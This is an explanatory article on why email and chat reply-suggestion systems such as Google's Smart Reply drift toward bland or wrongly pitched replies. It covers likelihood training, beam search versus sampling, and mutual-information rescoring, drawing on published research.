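# Why reply suggestion systems drift toward generic or wrongly pitched replies

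## How reply suggestion works and the two ways it goes wrong

Reply suggestion is a feature of email and chat programs. The software reads an incoming message and offers one or more replies, which the user can send with a tap or edit first. It is meant to save typing, especially on phones. Google launched its version, Smart Reply, in November 2015 in an email app called Inbox by Gmail. Microsoft's Outlook, Apple's Mail and Messages, and Google's texting app now have similar features. Google's engineers described their system in *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016). They found that about a quarter of email replies had 20 tokens or fewer (a token is roughly a word or a punctuation mark). By then, Smart Reply was assisting with 10% of the replies that Inbox users sent from phones.

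Suggested replies have two recurring weaknesses. Many could answer almost any message, and some would be embarrassing to send to the recipient. Google's engineers ran into both problems at once before they released the product.

### The "I love you" prototype

An early prototype of Smart Reply suggested "I love you" in response to seemingly any email. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), the post that announced the feature, explains that the engineers had trained the model to produce likely replies. People write "I love you", "Thanks" and "Sounds good" very often, so these phrases were safe choices whenever the model was unsure. To correct this, the engineers weighed each reply's likelihood against its prior probability, which is how common the reply is regardless of the message.

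*Computer, respond to this email* (Miklós, 2015), a product post with the same title and date as the research post, adds that the phrase was a common suggestion when Google tested the feature on its own staff. Miklós, an engineer on the project, credits staff feedback with fixing the problem and does not mention prior probabilities. Both accounts can be true, since complaints may have exposed the problem and adjusting for prior probabilities may have solved it. Only the research post gives a mechanism, though, and Kannan and colleagues confirm that the finished system penalised replies that suit a broad range of messages.

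"I love you" is a bad suggested reply for two reasons. First, it is generic, meaning it would fit a very wide range of messages. A specific reply fits the message it answers much better than it fits most others. Second, it is in the wrong register for most of the people who email a Google employee. Register is the level of formality, warmth and familiarity, which should suit the relationship and occasion.

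Either fault can occur without the other. Before any correction, Google's 2016 model ranked "Yes!" among its ten most probable replies to a question about joining a meeting tomorrow. Hardly anyone would take offence at "Yes!", but it can answer any yes-or-no question. "Wanna get together tomorrow?", which Google Research lists among the prototype's suggestions, is fairly specific because few messages call for it, but a job applicant would not send it to a prospective employer.

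The two faults differ in what one must know to detect them. Genericness is a relation between a reply and a message, and the text of many emails is enough to measure it. Register also depends on who is reading, which the text may not reveal. Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021), in *I Can’t Reply with That*, a Microsoft-led study of bad email suggestions, built an experiment around this. They kept an email and its reply fixed and changed the stated sender, who could be a coworker, supervisor, sibling, parent, friend or mentor. In one of their pairs the email asks the recipient to resend something and the reply is "Yup." A sibling would hardly notice; a supervisor might. (The study covers other faults too, such as commiserating over good news, but those come from misreading the message.)

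### One message through the 2016 system

Kannan and colleagues show how their system ranked answers to the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", so it is a convenient example to follow from arrival to suggestion.

The software first cleans the email. It discards anything not in English, splits the text into words and sentences, and replaces personal names, phone numbers and other rare items with placeholders. It also removes quoted text, greetings and sign-offs. This makes sense if the goal is to find the question in the email. But whether a message opens with "Hi John" or "Dear Professor Smith" is one of the best clues to the relationship between two people, and the software removes it before considering any reply.

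A small neural network called the triggering model then estimates how likely the user is to answer the email from a phone. The system offers suggestions only when the estimate clears a threshold, which happens for about 11% of messages. This is meant to filter out promotions and automatic notices, as well as open-ended questions and sensitive topics that a one-line reply would handle badly. For example, a newsletter that asks "Where do you want to go today?" has many valid answers but doesn't need a reply. In tests on later emails, the network ranked an email the user had answered above one from the comparison group 85.4% of the time.

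The triggering model takes in the words of the email, whether the sender is in the user's address book or social network, and whether the user has replied to this sender before. Google's system therefore had some information about the relationship in 2016, but used it only to decide whether to suggest replies, not which ones.

The meeting question passes, and goes to the scoring model. This is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a kind of neural network that processes text one word at a time and keeps a running numerical summary of what has gone by. It computes the likelihood P(y|x), the probability of reply y after message x, by multiplying together the probabilities of the successive words:

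P(y|x) = P(y₁|x) × P(y₂|x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The probability of the reply "Yes, I can" (ignoring the comma) is the probability of opening with "Yes", times the probability of "I" after "Yes", times the probability of "can" after "Yes, I".

These probabilities come from likelihood training. The engineers took real messages with the replies users had sent, and adjusted the network to make those replies as probable as possible, maximising the sum of log P(y|x) over all pairs of message x and reply y. Their corpus held 238 million messages, 153 million of them unanswered, which leaves about 85 million with a reply. The objective has no term for whether a reply was useful, polite or generic, so a hasty "Thanks" is as good a target as a considered answer.

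Kannan and colleagues ranked a list of permitted replies by how often each occurred in the corpus, ignoring the incoming email. The reply the user had actually sent was in the top ten 32% of the time, compared with 48% for the trained network. Using the message helps, but ranking by frequency alone was two thirds as successful.

Decoding is the step that turns the network's word probabilities into a reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives "Sure" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "I'll" a probability of 0.4, and that the most probable way to finish the reply has probability 0.3 after "Sure" but 0.7 after "I'll". A program that always takes the most probable next word starts with "Sure", so its reply has a probability of at most 0.15. Beam search keeps several unfinished replies going at once, so it finds "I'll be there", which has a probability of 0.28. Random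 sampling picks each word at random, in proportion to its probability, so it would start with "Sure" half the time and with a word other than "Sure" or "I'll" one time in ten. Beam search therefore tends to produce the most probable replies, while sampling produces a wider range that includes odd ones.

Smart Reply used beam search but limited it to a fixed, vetted list of replies called the response set. The list was needed because probable replies are not always fit to show. The engineers' examples of what might surface include "your the best!", "yup, got it thx", "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone". To build the list, they started with the few million most common sentences in users' email, used software to group these by intent (what a reply does, such as thanking or declining), and had human raters check the groups. The search could extend a partial reply only if the result matched the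 beginning of a reply on the list. When it kept 16 partial replies at each step, it found the same best reply as scoring the entire list 93% of the time.

Vetting the list is a blunt way to deal with register. It removes "thanks hon!" for everyone, including people writing to their spouses, and leaves replies that nobody will mind much, whoever sends them.

For the meeting question, the raw ranking was mostly one answer in different words, from "Yes, I'll be there", "Yes, I will be there" and "I'll be there" down to "Yes!" in tenth place. The penalty on broadly applicable replies pushed "Yes!" out of the top ten. The system then went down the list, skipping any reply whose intent it had already covered. Since everything near the top was an acceptance, it ran the scoring model again over refusals only to fill the third slot. The user would have seen "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and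 "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". These offer a better choice than the raw ranking because they include both acceptances and a refusal, though "Yes, I can" still answers any question that starts with "Can you".

### Three designs

The 2016 system was a hybrid because Google used an LSTM generator, a model that writes word by word and could in principle produce any sentence, to pick replies from a list.

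A matching model picks replies from a fixed list instead of writing them. It turns the incoming message and each reply into vectors (lists of numbers), then scores how well each reply fits the message, often by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Because the list stays the same, the program can compute the reply vectors once and store them. Each new message then needs only one pass through a network and a quick search, which matters for a service that handles hundreds of millions of messages a day. Strope and Kurzweil (2017), in *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*, reported that Google's rebuilt version for Gmail was more efficient and produced a higher share of usable suggestions. By then, Smart Reply's share of mobile replies in Inbox had grown to about 12%.

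A fixed list limits how specific a suggestion can be, regardless of how the replies are scored. The list consists of sentences that many people have written, so it cannot contain the user's flight number or the name of an aunt's dog. Even short replies vary widely. In a sample of 10 million replies of no more than ten tokens, Kannan and colleagues found that over 40% occurred only once.

Large language models, general-purpose text generators trained on vast amounts of writing, lift that limit. Given the whole thread, such a model can draft a complete email that mentions the particulars. It still produces text piece by piece from P(y|x), but x is much larger and y is not confined to a list. In September 2024, Google introduced Gmail replies that its Gemini model drafts from the full thread because, according to Google's *Gemini in Gmail will now provide contextual Smart Replies* (2024), users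 sometimes wanted to say more than "Sounds good to me!"

As of late 2026, Gmail has Suggested Replies, which Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* presents as an update to Smart Reply. In the post's example, an aunt asks whether to bring cake instead of pie to a family gathering, and Gmail drafts an answer in the user's own style. According to a Google help page, the drafts can include details from the user's other emails, such as flight times and hotel booking codes, though the personalised version works only in English and requires an eligible plan. Help me write, a separate Gmail tool, drafts whole emails from a short instruction. In November, Google extended the non-personalised version of this tool to all adult users of Workspace, its package for schools and employers (Google, 2026).

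Outlook offers both generations of reply suggestion. Microsoft's *Use suggested replies in Outlook* describes a feature much like those of 2016, in which a machine-learning model suggests three short responses to a message that can be answered briefly. Microsoft does not specify there whether the responses come from a fixed list. Copilot, the company's assistant built on large language models, instead drafts full replies from the whole conversation, according to *How to Use Copilot Smart Reply Suggestions in Outlook*, a guide by Chris Menard Training.

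Apple's Smart Reply is part of Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Introduces Contextual Call and Messages Features* (2026) reported in June that Smart Reply could now draw on the user's writing style, and Apple lists the personalised version for Mail and, in English only, for Messages. As of mid-November 2026, Google's texting app still suggested replies in much the same way whoever the user was texting, according to Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026) in *Google Messages is working on personalized Smart Replies*. They found an option for replies matched to the tone of the conversation in the code of a test version, but Google may never release it.

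## Why the most likely reply is often a bland one

Google's engineers traced the "I love you" suggestions to a model they had trained to produce likely replies. Even a model that had learned this task perfectly could put a bland reply first, so more email or a bigger network would not necessarily have fixed the problem.

Likelihood training maximises the sum of log P(y|x) over the observed pairs of message and reply. Suppose that 1,000 people receive the same message and 60 of them answer "Thanks!" The sum then contains 60 copies of log P("Thanks!"|x) and 940 terms for the other answers. The probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others. The sum peaks when each reply's probability equals its share of the answers, which is 0.06 for "Thanks!" A higher probability would lower the 940 terms by more in total than it raised the 60. Real messages rarely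 repeat word for word, so a network has to generalise from similar ones, but it is still trained to estimate how often people send each reply. Even perfectly accurate estimates can be a poor guide to which single reply to show.

### One meaning in a hundred wordings

Suppose a landlord writes, "The plumber can come on Thursday morning. Will someone be home?" Suppose also that 6% of tenants answer just "Thanks!" and 70% say that someone will be home, but in 100 different ways ("Yes, I'll be in", "Thursday's fine, I work from home"). The other 24% send assorted replies, none of them as common as "Thanks!"

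| Reply | Probability after this message, P(y\|x) | Prior probability, P(y) |
|---|---|---|
| "Thanks!" | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Each wording of "someone will be home" | 0.007 | 0.00001 |
| All 100 wordings together | 0.70 | 0.001 |

A program that ranks replies by likelihood puts "Thanks!" first because it is more than eight times as probable as any single wording of the useful answer. A program that draws a reply at random, in proportion to the same probabilities, gives the useful answer in some wording 70% of the time. Both programs use the same network, which is working correctly. The ranking goes wrong because it compares individual wordings, while the landlord cares only about the meaning.

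The last column shows that the message makes "Thanks!" only 1.2 times as probable as it is in general, but makes each useful wording 700 times as probable. A possible remedy is to rank replies by this ratio, as mutual-information scoring does.

If the wordings shared the 0.70 equally, 12 would be enough to produce the effect, rather than 100. Each would have a probability of about 0.058, which is lower than that of "Thanks!", whereas with 11 each would have about 0.064, which is higher. Real wordings don't share probability equally, and a stock phrase for the right answer can collect enough of it to win. This is probably why plain likelihood did tolerably well on Google's meeting question, which people often accept with "Yes, I'll be there".

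Translation shows how many ways one meaning can be worded. Ott, Auli and colleagues found in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) that an English sentence about the President cutting off a speaker occurs almost 800 times in a standard training corpus, with 36 different French translations. When they drew 10,000 translations per sentence from a trained model, these translations together covered only 24.9% of the model's total probability on average. Someone answering an email has more freedom than a translator, because the original text fixes the meaning of a translation.

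The more good answers there are, the less bad data it takes to make a bad answer the most likely one. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) calculated this for a perfectly trained model with flawed data, in which one of ten bad outputs sometimes replaced the proper one. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, a bad output becomes the most likely only when bad outputs make up more than a third of the data. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, a share of about 8 in 10³⁰ is enough. Generic replies are far more common than that, and they aren't flaws in the data, since people send them on purpose.

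Yoshida and colleagues then looked for the effect in real models, using an exact search, which is slow but certain to find the most probable output. For LLaMA-7B, a small language model from 2023, the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. An empty response is the extreme case of a generic reply, because there is only one way to write it and it goes with any message. When LLaMA's most probable response contained text, the instruction was usually a factual question with a single answer. For Alpaca and Guanaco, versions of LLaMA trained further on instructions and full responses, the share of empty responses fell to 16% and 7.7%, respectively. The instructions that still produced an empty response were generally open-ended.

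### What the network learned and what the program picks

A suggestion could be bland because the network gives common replies too much probability, or because the decoding method, which picks a reply from those probabilities, chooses common replies more often than people use them.

Ott and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the effects of the translation model from those of the search. They chose ten words in the translations of a training corpus and replaced each occurrence with one of two substitutes, at a rate they controlled. They then trained a new model on the altered text and counted the substitutes in its output. Random sampling reproduced the rate at every setting they tried, while beam search overused the more common substitute and underused the other. So the network had learned the right proportions, but beam search distorted them. For ordinary vocabulary, sampled translations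 also matched the word frequencies of the training data, except for very rare words, while beam search used common words too often.

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) translated between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali. Sampled translations had roughly the right length and mix of words, while those from beam search were usually too short. They attributed the problem mainly to choosing the single most probable output, rather than to likelihood training. Their alternative, minimum Bayes risk decoding, draws many samples and picks the candidate that is most similar to the others on average. For the landlord's message, about 70 of every 100 samples would say that someone will be home, so one of those replies should be chosen, provided the similarity measure gives paraphrases high scores.

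Eikema and Aziz also argued that the most probable translation has so little probability that it is essentially arbitrary. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on language models, accepts their criticism of the decision rule but examines what causes bad outputs to rank first. That seems the better question for replies, because an arbitrary top reply would change from message to message, while the most probable replies in conversation are monotonously alike.

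The best-known evidence comes from Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. They trained LSTMs on film subtitles to predict each line from the one before, and generated replies with a beam search that kept 200 candidates. The phrase "I don't know" occurs in 0.45% of the sentences in their training data, which they considered a high rate for such varied text. Yet four stock replies made up 32% of everything the model generated: "I don't know", "I don't know what you are talking about", "Oh my god" and a polite rejection of some unnamed idea. The first percentage counts sentences containing a phrase and the second counts whole replies, but that difference cannot explain so wide a gap. When a system always picks the top reply, a small lead is enough for one reply to exclude all the others. In the plumber example, only 6%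 of tenants' replies are "Thanks!", but the ranking program would show it every time.

Li and colleagues published scores that fit this account. After "How old are you?", the top reply was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79 (closer to zero is more probable). "Twenty-five" had −1.64, "Five" −1.66 and "Eight" −1.71. The probability of replying with an age is split among the possible ages, while the probability of "I don't know" is not divided this way. On Twitter conversations, a cruder search that always took the most probable next word used a wider range of words than the beam search did, because it more often missed the highest-scoring reply.

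Machine translation has a stranger version of this problem. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) ran an exact search for the most probable German translation of 2,169 English sentences. An ordinary beam search with ten candidates had missed it for 57.7% of them. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. With exact search, the score for overlap with human translations, which runs from 0 to 100, fell from 30.3 to 2.1, so the system had worked because its usual search often missed the most probable output. Stahlberg and Byrne took this as a serious failure of the model. Yoshida and colleagues saw the same thing in another translation model but interpreted it differently. The probability of an empty output does fall as sentences get longer, but the probability of any single good translation falls faster, because longer sentences have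 so many good translations.

Kannan and colleagues showed that Smart Reply's beam search nearly always found the reply that the network ranked first, and that the raw ranking still favoured common, unspecific replies. Faulty search therefore can't be the cause of this bias.

Sampling replies instead of always taking the most likely one has its own faults. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared pure sampling with beam search, which looks for the most likely text, by having GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continue passages from the web. It measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step, so predictable text has a low perplexity. Human text scored 12.38. Beam search scored 1.48, and 29% of its passages ended in a repeating loop, compared with 0.28% of the human ones. Pure sampling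 scored 22.73, and its text was often incoherent.

Holtzman and colleagues attributed the incoherence to tens of thousands of improbable words. Each has a tiny probability, but their combined probability is too high, so sampling picks one fairly often, and every odd word makes the next more likely to be odd. Their fix, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of next words whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the perplexity was 13.13, close to the human figure. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later gave a theoretical reason why such cut-offs help. Discarding words below some probability can guarantee that every remaining word could really occur there.

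Holtzman and colleagues also offered a conjecture about why human text is never the most probable text. They borrowed the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people avoid stating the obvious, so a writer who made every word as predictable as possible would be breaking a rule of conversation. The conjecture fits replies well, since the sender learns very little from a reply they could have predicted word for word.

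Yoshida and colleagues give an example in which the most probable output is correct and sampling produces errors. Someone takes a collection of perfect 100-word stories and misspells one word in ten. A story sampled from a perfect model of this collection would have about ten mistakes, while the most probable story would have none, because the correct spelling of each word is still the most likely. People's emails contain many one-off slips, which is a reason to choose the most probable replies, but they also repeat a few stock phrases, which makes those replies dull. And because the screen shows only three suggestions, one odd sampled reply takes up a third of them.

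### How far frequency alone gets

Kannan and colleagues compared their network with a ranking by frequency alone. Besides measuring how often the user's actual reply ranked in the top ten, they computed a finer score, the mean reciprocal rank. For each test email, they divided 1 by the position of the user's actual reply, then averaged the results. The score would be 1 if that reply always came first and 0.5 if it always came second.

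| How the program ranked replies | Mean reciprocal rank | True reply in top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.0004 | 0.1% |
| By frequency, ignoring the email | 0.155 | 36.8% |
| Simple network that ignores word order | 0.197 | 42.5% |
| Smart Reply's LSTM | 0.267 | 57.9% |

Frequency alone achieves 58% of the LSTM's score on this measure, so a system judged by how well it predicts the actual reply can get much of its score from popularity. Predicting "Thanks" also earns as much credit as predicting a reply that only one email in a million would get.

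The test flatters frequency in one respect. Kannan and colleagues could include only emails whose true reply was on the response set, which holds only common sentences. A ranking by popularity has nothing to offer for the many replies that people write just once. (Nor does the LSTM, as long as it must choose from the list.)

### Other explanations

The argument so far assumes that the network's probabilities are accurate. Real networks make errors, and several researchers have looked for the cause of bland replies in those errors.

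Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, asked why the same type of network writes full-length translations but curt dialogue. They suspected that the difference lay in the data, because a remark can have many valid replies with different meanings, while a sentence has only a few valid translations. To test this, they made translation more like conversation by shuffling some of the pairs in an English–German corpus, so that an English sentence might be paired with an unrelated German one. The network's translations were 98.9% as long as the human ones with no shuffling, 92.6% with three quarters of the pairs shuffled, and 74.0% with all of them shuffled. The replies from their dialogue system, trained on film scripts, were 81.3% as long as the human ones. As shuffling increased, the variety of vocabulary also fell slowly at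 first and then sharply.

The experiment only partly supports the conjecture that output becomes generic when a message has many valid replies, because a random German sentence is not a second valid translation. When every pair is random, the English gives no information about the German, and the network can do no better than learn the prior probability P(y). The experiment therefore shows output becoming shorter and more generic as the input becomes less informative, with little change until most of the pairs are wrong. Dialogue falls somewhere between correct pairs and random ones. The dialogue system also had only 221,000 training pairs, against 5.8 million for translation, which may explain some of the gap between them. Wei and colleagues say only that many valid replies could be one cause.

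Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, put the blame squarely on learning. They split the task of producing a reply into choosing its words and putting them in order:

log P(y|x) = log P(S|x) + log P(y|S, x)

S is the set of words in the reply. If a message has many valid replies, the words they share ("I", "is", "that") get the most probability in the first term, and the words that make each reply specific get little. According to the derivation, the second term depends mostly on which word orders are common in the language and hardly at all on the message. Both terms therefore favour generic replies. The derivation relies on some strong simplifications. For example, it assumes that the message determines the probability of each word separately, which is not how a word-by-word network works.

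Wu and colleagues' experiment is more persuasive. They trained networks on about six million exchanges from Douban, a Chinese social media site, and human judges rated the replies to 100 messages. The judges found 27.0% of the ordinary network's replies informative. Rescoring its output by mutual information raised this to only 28.2%, while a penalty during training that pushed down irrelevant replies raised it to 36.4%. Wu and colleagues concluded that the fundamental fault arises in learning and that changing the search comes too late to fix it. The penalised network also predicted unseen replies better (a perplexity of 85.6 against 110.0), so ordinary training had left its probabilities less accurate than they could have been. The judges also rated over half of the ordinary network's replies irrelevant or ungrammatical, which an argument about wordings can't explain. But decoding may still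 be partly responsible, because Wu and colleagues ran the ordinary network only with beam search, and we can't tell how often its sampled replies would have been informative.

Too little context may also make replies bland. In their survey *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in*, Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen (2023) report that Serban and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2016, along with too little data and an abundance of punctuation marks that dominates the error signal during training. Too little data can hardly be the full explanation, because Smart Reply's network favoured unspecific replies after training on about 85 million pairs. Punctuation might slow learning, but it does not change what the model is trained to learn, since an accurate model would predict both commas and rare words at their true frequency.

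Context matters more. Smart Reply deleted quoted text, so its network never saw the earlier messages in a thread, and Wei and colleagues point out that extra information narrows the range of plausible replies. But it narrows the range of meanings more than the range of wordings. Suppose the landlord's earlier emails show that the tenant works from home on Thursdays, which raises the probability of the useful answer from 0.70 to 0.90 and halves that of "Thanks!" to 0.03 (again, invented figures). Each of the 100 wordings of the useful answer now has a probability of 0.009, so "Thanks!" is still the most likely reply.

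Noisy data does make the problem worse. The subtitles that Li and colleagues used don't mark who is speaking, so some of the "replies" come from the same speaker or another scene, much like the shuffled pairs of Wei and colleagues. This may be why their network's second choice after "How old are you?" included "I'm fine", which hardly anyone would say. Ott and colleagues found that in 1.1% to 2.0% of the pairs in two translation corpora, the "translation" was largely a copy of the original. Beam search produced copies more often than they occurred in the data, and more often still as the search became more thorough. Filtering the training data and forbidding copies repaired most of the damage.

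An engineer can delete a copied sentence from the training data because it is a mistake. But people really do reply "Thanks!", so deleting those replies would make what the network learns about people's habits less accurate.

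## Scoring replies by mutual information

Li and colleagues proposed ranking replies by the ratio of P(y|x) to P(y), which in the landlord example is 1.2 for "Thanks!" and 700 for each wording of the useful answer. The logarithm of the ratio is the pointwise mutual information between message and reply, a measure that speech recognition researchers had used since the 1980s:

log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))] = log P(y|x) − log P(y)

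The left-hand side compares how often the message and the reply occur together to how often they would if they were unrelated. The two sides are equal because P(x, y), the probability of the pair, is P(x) times P(y|x).

The ratio also stays the same when a useful answer can be worded in many ways. If the answer is spread evenly over 100 wordings, each wording has 1/100 of the answer's probability after the message and 1/100 of its prior probability, so its ratio is still 700.

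### Two forms of the rule

Li and colleagues added a weight, λ (lambda), that controls how heavily the rule penalises common replies. The program chooses the reply y with the highest value of

log P(y|x) − λ log P(y)

With λ at 0, this is ordinary ranking by likelihood, and with λ at 1 it is ranking by the ratio. Bayes' theorem gives a second form of the same rule. It says that P(y) equals P(y|x) times P(x), divided by P(x|y). Putting this into the rule gives

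(1 − λ) log P(y|x) + λ log P(x|y) − λ log P(x)

The last term depends only on the message, so it is the same for every candidate reply and cannot affect the ranking. What remains is

(1 − λ) log P(y|x) + λ log P(x|y)

P(x|y) is the probability of the message given the reply. It measures how well someone who saw only the reply could guess the message. "Thursday's fine, I work from home" narrows the possibilities a lot, whereas "Thanks!" could be a reply to almost anything.

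### How large λ should be

Suppose the network also gives the garbled sentence "Home plumber is Thursday yes" a probability of 0.0001 after the landlord's message and a prior probability of 0.00000001. Both probabilities are tiny, but their ratio is 10,000, far higher than that of the useful answer. The table shows each reply's score at three values of λ, using natural logarithms.

| Reply | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
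|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks!" | **−2.81** | −1.32 | 0.18 |
| Each wording of "someone will be home" | −4.96 | **0.79** | 6.55 |
| Garbled sentence | −9.21 | 0.00 | **9.21** |

The rarer a reply is, the faster its score rises with λ. The useful answer overtakes "Thanks!" when λ reaches about 0.25, and the garbled sentence overtakes both when λ passes about 0.62, so the rule picks the useful answer only between those values.

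The window of suitable λ values varies from message to message. If tenants spread the same 70% over 1,000 wordings instead of 100, each wording would have a probability of 0.0007 and a prior of 0.000001, and the window would shrink to between about 0.41 and 0.42. A λ that suits one email can therefore produce "Thanks!" for another and nonsense for a third.

Li and colleagues expected ungrammatical replies to score too low to be chosen whenever λ was below 1, because P(y|x) should lower their scores more than the second term raises them. In practice, their program kept finding ungrammatical replies whose scores P(y|x) had not lowered enough. This is probably because the network's estimates for sentences outside its training data are rough, so the ratio of two such estimates can be far too high by chance. A search through thousands of candidates tends to find those cases.

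### Two procedures

Li and colleagues trained their networks by likelihood, as usual, and applied the new rule only when choosing a reply, so that they could change λ without retraining. Each form of the rule needed its own approximation.

The first form subtracts the score of a language model, which estimates P(y) without seeing the message, so they called it the anti-language model. It fits easily into a beam search. At each step the program takes the log-probability of the next word given the message and subtracts λ times its log-probability without the message. But a language model gives high probabilities to fluent sentences as well as common ones, so subtracting its score penalises good grammar. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty to only the first few words:

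log U(y) = log P(y₁) + log P(y₂|y₁) + … + log P(y_g|y₁, …, y_{g−1})

Here g is the number of words that the penalty covers. The penalty stops early for two reasons. The opening words largely determine the rest of the sentence, so penalizing them adds the most variety. The message also has less influence on the network as the reply gets longer, and the garbled stretches tended to come late in long sentences. A penalty that faded gradually worked no better than one that stopped abruptly. The final score, log P(y|x) − λ log U(y) + γN, includes a bonus γ for each of the reply's N words, because length turned out to matter too.

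The second form needs P(x|y), which the program cannot compute until the reply is complete. Trying every possible reply is out of the question, so Li and colleagues worked in stages:

1. A beam search with 200 candidates produces a list of complete replies, using P(y|x) alone.
2. A reverse model, which is the same kind of network trained with messages and replies swapped, computes P(x|y) for each reply on the list.
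3. The program reorders the list by a weighted combination of both scores and the length of the reply.

The ordinary network generates the candidates, so most of them are grammatical, which keeps garbled sentences from being selected. But the method can't select a good reply that isn't among the candidates.

### What it achieved on Twitter and film dialogue

The main experiment used 23 million short exchanges from Twitter. Li and colleagues tested the systems on 2,114 conversations and measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for word overlap with human replies. They also counted distinct words and distinct pairs of adjacent words, each as a share of all words generated.

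| How the program chose replies | BLEU | Distinct words | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, beam search | 4.31 | 2.3% | 10.7% |
| Likelihood, most probable next word each time | 4.51 | 3.2% | 14.8% |
| Anti-language model | 4.86 | 3.3% | 17.5% |
| Reverse model | 5.22 | 5.1% | 27.0% |

The BLEU scores are low because a good reply can share no words with the human one. The test also somewhat favoured the new rule, because the conversations were chosen partly for how interesting they were, which put dull replies at a disadvantage.

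For 1,000 of the conversations, five judges compared each pair of systems. The reverse model had a modest gain of 0.11 over the beam-search baseline (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14), where 0 would mean no preference. Li and colleagues had told the judges to prefer replies that were specific to the conversation, so the result shows that the replies became more specific, but not that people would rather send them. The judges also preferred the reverse model by 0.29 to an older translation-style system that used far more distinct words (9.8%), so variety alone was not enough to win their preference.

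On film subtitles, the anti-language model raised BLEU from 1.28 to 1.74, while the reverse model reached only 1.44. Li and colleagues attributed the reverse model's smaller gain to the candidate list, which on this data had so many stock phrases that reordering it could achieve little. Li's thesis, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), gives different figures for the subtitles, with the reverse model ahead at 8.26, against 7.60 for the anti-language model and 7.16 for the baseline. The subtitle results are therefore poor evidence for preferring either method, though both beat plain likelihood in both sets of figures.

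The sample replies show problems that the scores don't capture. To a question about how long it takes to learn a drill, the baseline replied "I don't even know", while the reverse model replied "Like 2 weeks ago!!", which is on topic but in the wrong tense. Asked "How old are you?", the anti-language model listed "Twenty-eight", "Twenty-four" and then "Long".

Other replies are specific but oddly intimate. When someone on Twitter wrote that they were waiting with biscuits, the reverse model produced "I'll send you a pic when I get home xx". Its reply to a declaration of love was "I love you too, baby." Scoring by mutual information doesn't prevent such replies, because they fit the message closely and the score doesn't take into account who will read them. It stopped Google's prototype from suggesting "I love you" to everyone, but it would still favour the phrase in reply to an affectionate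 email, whoever sent it.

### Smart Reply's lighter version

Smart Reply's correction for common replies was a version of the same idea, though Google did not publish its formula. Google Research mentions only "some measure" of a reply's prior probability, and Kannan and colleagues call the step "light normalization". They published the top ten replies to "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" before and after normalization.

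| Rank | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, I'll be there. | Sure, I'll be there. |
| 2 | Yes, I will be there. | Yes, I can. |
| 3 | I'll be there. | Yes, I can be there. |
| 4 | Yes, I can. | Yes, I'll be there. |
| 5 | What time? | Sure, I can be there. |
| 6 | I'll be there! | Yeah, I can. |
| 7 | I will be there. | Yeah, I'll be there. |
| 8 | Sure, I'll be there. | Sure, I can. |
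| 9 | Yes, I can be there. | Yes. I can. |
| 10 | Yes! | Yes, I will be there. |

The list changes only slightly. It loses "Yes!" and the three versions of "I'll be there" that don't start by answering the question, while replies with "can", which echo the wording of the message, move up. It also loses "What time?", the only reply on the first list that wasn't an acceptance, so the second list offers even less choice of meaning. Two replies beginning with "Yeah" are new, perhaps because they are rarer than their "Yes" equivalents, which suggests that a penalty on common wordings can also make suggestions more casual.

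Google could use this approach without suggesting garbled sentences, whatever the value of λ, because Smart Reply chose from a vetted list. Kannan and colleagues did not report how the normalisation affected the number of suggestions people used.

### Lists that are too alike, and replies that echo

The reverse-model procedure can only reorder its candidates, and beam search tends to produce near-duplicates. *Teaching Machines to Converse* notes that these often differ only in punctuation or in small changes to a word. Li and colleagues had tried penalizing overlapping words, but this produced different wordings of the same meaning, such as "I haven't a clue" and "I don't know", and brought no improvement.

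The thesis proposes changing the search itself. When the program extends each unfinished reply, it ranks the possible next words and lowers each one's score by a penalty that grows with its rank. For example, if the unfinished replies are "he" and "it", "he is" and "it is" each take the smallest penalty, while "he has" and "it has" take a larger one. "It is" can then rank above "he has" even if its original score was lower, so the list keeps replies with different beginnings.

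Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, got variety by sampling. They trained a version of GPT-2 on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. For each message, it generated 16 replies, drawing each word at random from the ten most probable. They then used a reverse model to pick the reply from which the message was easiest to predict. This amounts to setting λ to 1 in the second stage, which would risk selecting nonsense in an open search. Here the sampler had already excluded improbable words, so few of the replies were nonsense.

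Compared with always taking the most probable next word, this raised the share of distinct word pairs from 26.3% to 45.6%, while BLEU, which counts matches of up to four words, fell from 4.56 to 3.94. On 2,000 test messages, judges found the reordered replies more informative than the plain model's in 54% of comparisons and less informative in 41%, and more relevant in 52% and less relevant in 40%. They also rated the reordered replies slightly more informative than those of real Reddit users, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to the users' in-jokes and eccentricities. The reordered replies were about 40% longer than the plain model's, which may have made them look more informative.

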